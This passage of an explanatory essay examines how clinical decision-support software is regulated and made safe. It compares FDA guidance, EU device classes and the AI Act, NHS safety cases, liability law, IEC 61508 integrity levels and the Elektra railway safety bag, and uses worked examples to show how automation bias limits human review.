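Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its policy of not enforcing the rule if it sees a need, so a developer who relies on the policy has less security than one whose software is exempt by law. They also wonder whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, because doctors may act on risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

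One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will not take enforcement action over this program, but it does not extend this policy to a version that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff, explain that the 24-hour version fails the criterion about independent review. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said how far ahead a program must predict to avoid enforcement.

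A calculator such as QRISK2, which predicts risk over ten years, would probably predict far enough ahead. But the British patients received wrong scores because software misread their records, and that can happen whatever period a prediction covers.

### Three kinds of advice under the American rules

A drug-interaction warning is the easiest case. Both versions of the guidance exempt it if the doctor can review its basis. Under the 2026 version, the warning should use current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, and preferably link directly to them. Warnings that a drug is unsafe for patients with a particular disease can also qualify, so the Boston metformin rule probably would. If a hospital kept the old threshold of 50 after the label changed, its rule would no longer meet the FDA's description, but the FDA might never find out because it does not review exempt software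 before hospitals use it.

Software that reads a fetal heart trace or an ECG is a device under both versions, even if it only suggests another test, because it analyses a signal. One FDA example of a device is a program that looks at five successive intervals between heartbeats, finds a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up. A single blood pressure reading, however, counts as medical information. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between one measurement and a continuous stream, and it treats hourly readings of blood oxygen and heart rate as a pattern.

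A diagnosis in a heart-monitor report also counts as medical information. Software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from such a report and lists treatments can therefore be exempt. The ECG studies showed that doctors leave some false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation uncorrected, so the exempt software might suggest anticoagulants for a condition the patient does not have, even though the guideline it displays as its basis is sound.

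The FDA mentions "AI/ML techniques" but not language models, so developers have to work out how the rules apply from the nearest examples, such as a program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. Under the 2022 guidance, this program would have been a device if it gave a single diagnosis. The FDA will now not regulate it if the alternatives are highly improbable and a professional reviews the result. A developer using a fixed rule can check in advance that only one option is appropriate, but a language model writes a new answer each time, so its developer would have to show this for answers nobody has seen yet.

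Independent review is a bigger obstacle. The FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The program remains a device because doctors cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. Developers of language models would struggle to explain which factors most influenced any particular answer. A product that retrieves a guideline and shows how the patient matches it has a better case for not being a device, although the model may have misread the passage it displays.

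The same product may also handle both routine and urgent cases. AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, might comment on a mild rash and then on an infant with low blood oxygen. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the independent review criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time for the review. An American developer could exclude emergencies from the product's intended use, but clinicians might still use it in an emergency.

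### Whether doctors will review the basis

The exemption assumes that doctors who can review the basis for advice will do so often enough to catch mistakes in it. The FDA says automation bias increases in urgent situations, which is one reason it regulates software used in them. For other decisions, it recommends giving doctors information about the software's purpose, inputs, method and validation, and says some developers may need to test usability.

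The basis for a computer's ECG reading is about as easy to review as any could be, since the trace is in front of the doctor. Yet residents in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues agreed with about two thirds of the computer's wrong readings.

For a recommendation with a linked source, the share of errors that doctors catch by checking the source is:

share caught = P(source reveals the error) × P(doctor opens the source) × P(doctor recognises the error, given that the source reveals it and is open)

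In an invented example, the source reveals 60% of errors, doctors open it 30% of the time, and they recognise 70% of the errors it reveals. They therefore catch 12.6% of all errors (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7). If the developer adds detail so that the source reveals 90% of errors, doctors catch 18.9%. If doctors instead open the source 60% of the time, without the added detail, they catch 25.2%.

Doctors may not open the explanation because they lack time. A doctor who receives 60 recommendations a day and takes two minutes to check each one would need two hours. The shorter explanations in the 2026 guidance may help because doctors are more likely to read them, but a shorter explanation may also omit the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

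Doctors cannot review the basis for advice that fails to appear. The FDA recommends that software tell doctors about missing or unexpected data. This would help if a program detected that a patient's kidney test was missing, but it would not have helped the patients on amiodarone whose reminders disappeared after a code change.

### European classes based on possible harm

The European Union has no similar exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a device if the manufacturer intends it for diagnosing or treating individual patients. In 2017, applying earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software can be a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses.

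Software that informs such decisions is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. From class IIa upwards, an independent body has to assess the manufacturer's evidence.

| Software | United States, 2022 | United States, 2026 | European Union |
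|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction warning | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis | Same | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Fetal heart monitoring with alerts | Device | Device | Device, probably class IIb or III |
| Language model that gives doctors one diagnosis from written notes | Device | Uncertain, though the FDA may leave it alone | Device if sold for this purpose, class IIa or higher |

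The European approach seems better suited to software such as the leukaemia program LISA, because a wrong chemotherapy dose can kill a child even if the program clearly explains how it reached the dose. But it may also require the developer of a simple drug warning to pay for an outside assessment, which could discourage useful software.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need an independent assessment, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias. The Act can cover both learned models and software that draws conclusions from stored knowledge, but probably not software that only applies a single fixed threshold. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed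 the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Two safety cases in England

Even an approved device can become unsafe when a hospital connects it to other software or uses it in a new way. In England, two NHS standards address this risk. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it. Both organisations must write a clinical safety case and keep a hazard log, which records each hazard's causes, safeguards and remaining risk. Each also needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management.

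*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes this work for software that three NHS trusts were trying out. The software examines digital images of prostate biopsies, marks suspicious tissue and grades any cancer, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis.

The FDA approved the cancer detection module only for checking a slide after the pathologist had reached a judgement. The module's British certification also allowed pathologists to see the result while reading the slide, and the NHS trusts used it this way. This may save time, but the pathologist no longer makes an independent first reading.

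Jia and colleagues analysed one of the trusts in detail. This hospital did not want the software to have patients' identities, so other systems removed them before sending the images and matched the results to patients afterwards. This created a risk of attaching a result to the wrong patient, which the hospital guarded against with a unique web link for each patient. The manufacturer could hardly have included this risk in its hazard log, because the hospital's arrangement created it.

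The team found eight hazards by asking what would happen if the software's output were missing, unwanted, late or incorrect. The table shows five of them.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Software marks a healthy slide as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Software finds cancer but also highlights healthy tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
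| Software and pathologist grade the cancer differently | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The severity of a mistake depends on the whole case. If the software misses cancer on one slide but finds it on another from the same patient, the mistake may not change the diagnosis.

For seven of the eight hazards, one safeguard listed in the log is the instruction that pathologists should make the final decision. The log also lists training and testing of the model, and laboratories can stain doubtful tissue to check for cancer. But a pathologist who has wrongly accepted the software's answer might see no need for the stain.

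A hazard log gives each hazard its own row, so it is easy to overlook a weakness that affects several of them. Suppose each of the seven hazards occurs 20 times a year, for a total of 140 errors. If pathologists catch 95% of them, seven get through, but if automation bias lowers the catch rate to 70%, 42 get through. The hospital should therefore separately examine how well pathologists catch the software's errors.

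### Who is liable for flawed advice

If a doctor harms a patient by following wrong advice from software, the patient may be able to sue the doctor, the developer or both, depending on the country. In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, Prictor (2022) examines Australian law using the hypothetical case of a patient who has had a heart attack.

A drug database puts alpha-blockers in one group, beta-blockers in another, and drugs with both effects in a third. A programmer wrongly assumes that the beta-blocker group includes drugs with both effects. A patient is already taking a drug with both effects, but the program finds no beta-blocker on the record and recommends one. The clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose three days after going home.

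Prictor thinks a court would probably find that the clinician had breached the duty of care. The court would consider whether the danger was foreseeable and how much effort it would have taken to check the patient's medicines. The clinician could argue that relying on the software was accepted professional practice, but Prictor doubts that respected doctors would defend complete reliance on it. Evidence that such software often malfunctions could weaken the clinician's defence, because it makes an error more foreseeable.

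The patient's family could also sue the developer for negligence, but they would first have to establish that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. A doctor's duty of care is well established. The family may have another claim under Australian consumer law.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will give patients a clearer claim against manufacturers. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. The directive does not remove the doctor's own liability.

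Making doctors liable gives them a reason to check the advice, but not the time or information they need to do so. In Prictor's example, the developer did not tell clinicians where the rules came from, how they had been tested or when they were last updated. The developer could have found the error by testing the rules on one patient taking a drug with both effects, whereas the clinician had to notice it while discharging a patient.

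### Integrity levels and AI in industrial safety

Industrial engineers often begin by deciding how reliable a protective function has to be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that a plant needs only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, they correspond to these probabilities that it fails when needed:

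| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The higher levels also call for stricter methods of design and testing.

High safety integrity levels (SILs) are difficult to reach when a person has to act on the software's advice. Suppose a diagnostic program fails to recommend a necessary shutdown once in 1,000 emergencies, and operators fail to carry out a correct recommendation once in 20. If nobody shuts the plant down without a recommendation, the total probability of failure is 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.05), or about 5.1%. The program's own failure probability is at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, but the total is in the range for SIL 1. Even a perfect program would lower the total only to 5%.

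Testing alone also becomes impractical at the higher levels. By the same calculation as for reactor diagnosis, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that if safety depends on the AI itself, engineers also need to understand how the system works or have control over it.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has an entry on artificial intelligence for fault correction, which means using AI to work out what has gone wrong in a system and adjust the system to deal with it. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and advises against it at SILs 2, 3 and 4. The entry is not a general ban on AI, and it does not directly address software that only advises an operator, although unanticipated faults are a problem for both fault-correcting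 and advisory software.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, points out that developers build AI with very different methods from those that conventional safety standards recommend. They therefore cannot show that it is safe simply by following those standards. They need another argument, and one possibility is to make safety depend on a simpler system that checks the AI.

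### Elektra's safety bag

Elektra, a railway interlocking that Alcatel developed in Austria in the 1980s, uses rules for this kind of check. An interlocking prevents trains from receiving conflicting routes. One part of Elektra processes the signaller's request and works out the commands for points and signals. A separate part, called a safety bag, checks the commands against its own safety rules before they take effect. The two parts use different programming methods, which makes them less likely to contain the same mistake.

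A simplified rule for turning a signal green might be:

every track section on the route is clear ∧ all points are locked in position ∧ no conflicting route is set → allow green

Suppose a signaller requests a route while a train is still standing on its third section. A mistake in the main program causes it to issue the command for green. The safety bag detects that the section is occupied and blocks the command, so the signal stays red and the approaching train waits.

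The safety bag's developers only have to show that it never allows a dangerous command. It does not have to find the best route or decide which train should go first. It can reject any command it cannot confirm is safe, because a stationary train is usually safe. Too many rejections would make the railway unreliable, but engineers can tolerate far more delays than collisions.

Suppose the main program issues a million commands, of which 100 are unsafe. If the checker fails to stop 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands, the expected number that get through is 0.1. If it also wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 safe commands, it causes about 1,000 delays. The developers could make the checker's rules stricter, which would stop more unsafe commands but cause more delays. This calculation assumes that the main program's unsafe commands are no harder for the checker to recognise than unsafe commands in general. But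 if the main program and the checker have the same wrong information about where a train is, the checker may allow every command that results from it.

Winther and Fredriksen recommend similar arrangements for AI that controls machinery. A monitor watches the state of the system and hands control to proven conventional software if the AI takes the system outside defined limits. Engineers then have to show that the monitor will react in time, that the conventional software can keep the system safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with that software. They do not have to show that the AI itself is safe. Winther and Fredriksen leave human users out of this analysis.

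Doctors often have no safe default like a railway's red signal. If a program does not recommend chemotherapy because a child's blood count is uncertain, the delay may protect the child's bone marrow but let the cancer grow. A safety bag physically prevents a command from taking effect, but a doctor may follow advice that should have been stopped.

Some medical decisions are closer to the railway case. A prescribing system can refuse any dose above an absolute maximum and require the doctor to enter another. Prictor describes a Korean hospital where a system intended to warn about or block dangerous prescriptions let through nine orders above the maximum dose. Staff found and corrected an error in the program, and no more such orders appeared. Anyone could recognise this failure by comparing the dose with a fixed limit, but it is much harder to recognise when a program has recommended the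 wrong one of two reasonable treatments.

### The skeleton of a safety case

A safety case has to connect the software, its data and the people who use it in a single argument. Engineers often draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate but connected arguments for the AI model, the system around it, and ethical questions such as fairness.

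For the metformin warning described at the beginning, the main claim might be that doctors in a particular clinic prescribe metformin with acceptably low risk when they have the warning. "Acceptably low" would need a definition, such as fewer harmful prescriptions than without the warning and no increase in untreated diabetes. The table lists possible supporting claims.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Likely weakness |
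|---|---|---|
| The threshold follows current guidance | Named guideline, specialist review and a date for the next review | National guidelines differ and change |
| The program applies it correctly | Tests with kidney results above, below and exactly on the threshold | Usually the strongest part of the case |
| The program has the right kidney result | Tests with real codes and units, old results and missing results | A laboratory may change a code later |
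| Doctors reject wrong warnings | An experiment that includes some wrong warnings | Often only an instruction to use clinical judgement |
| Doctors notice danger when a warning is missing | An experiment that removes some warnings | Developers may not have tested this |
| Staff find and correct faults | Alert counts, repeated tests and incident reports | Missing warnings rarely lead to reports |

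The main claim needs all of these, because strong evidence for one cannot make up for a failure of another.

The claims about doctors usually have the weakest evidence, and they can affect the estimate of risk the most. Suppose testing shows that between 200 and 300 of 100,000 warnings and recommendations are wrong, but the hospital knows only that doctors reject between 30% and 90% of the wrong ones. Doctors could then follow between 20 and 210 pieces of wrong advice. If an experiment established that doctors reject 60%, the range would narrow to 80 to 120. If the hospital instead spent its money on proving that exactly 250 were wrong, the range would still be 25 to 175.

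Safety cases also have critics. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Yet Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety. They can also turn into paperwork, a problem raised in the review of the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

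A safety case can state in advance what evidence would prove its argument wrong. For example, if it assumes that doctors reject 60% of wrong advice, the hospital could review 50 cases of wrong advice each year. If doctors had rejected only 20 of them (40%), the hospital would have to recalculate the risk, and could add a pharmacist's check or switch the tool off until it had a better safeguard.
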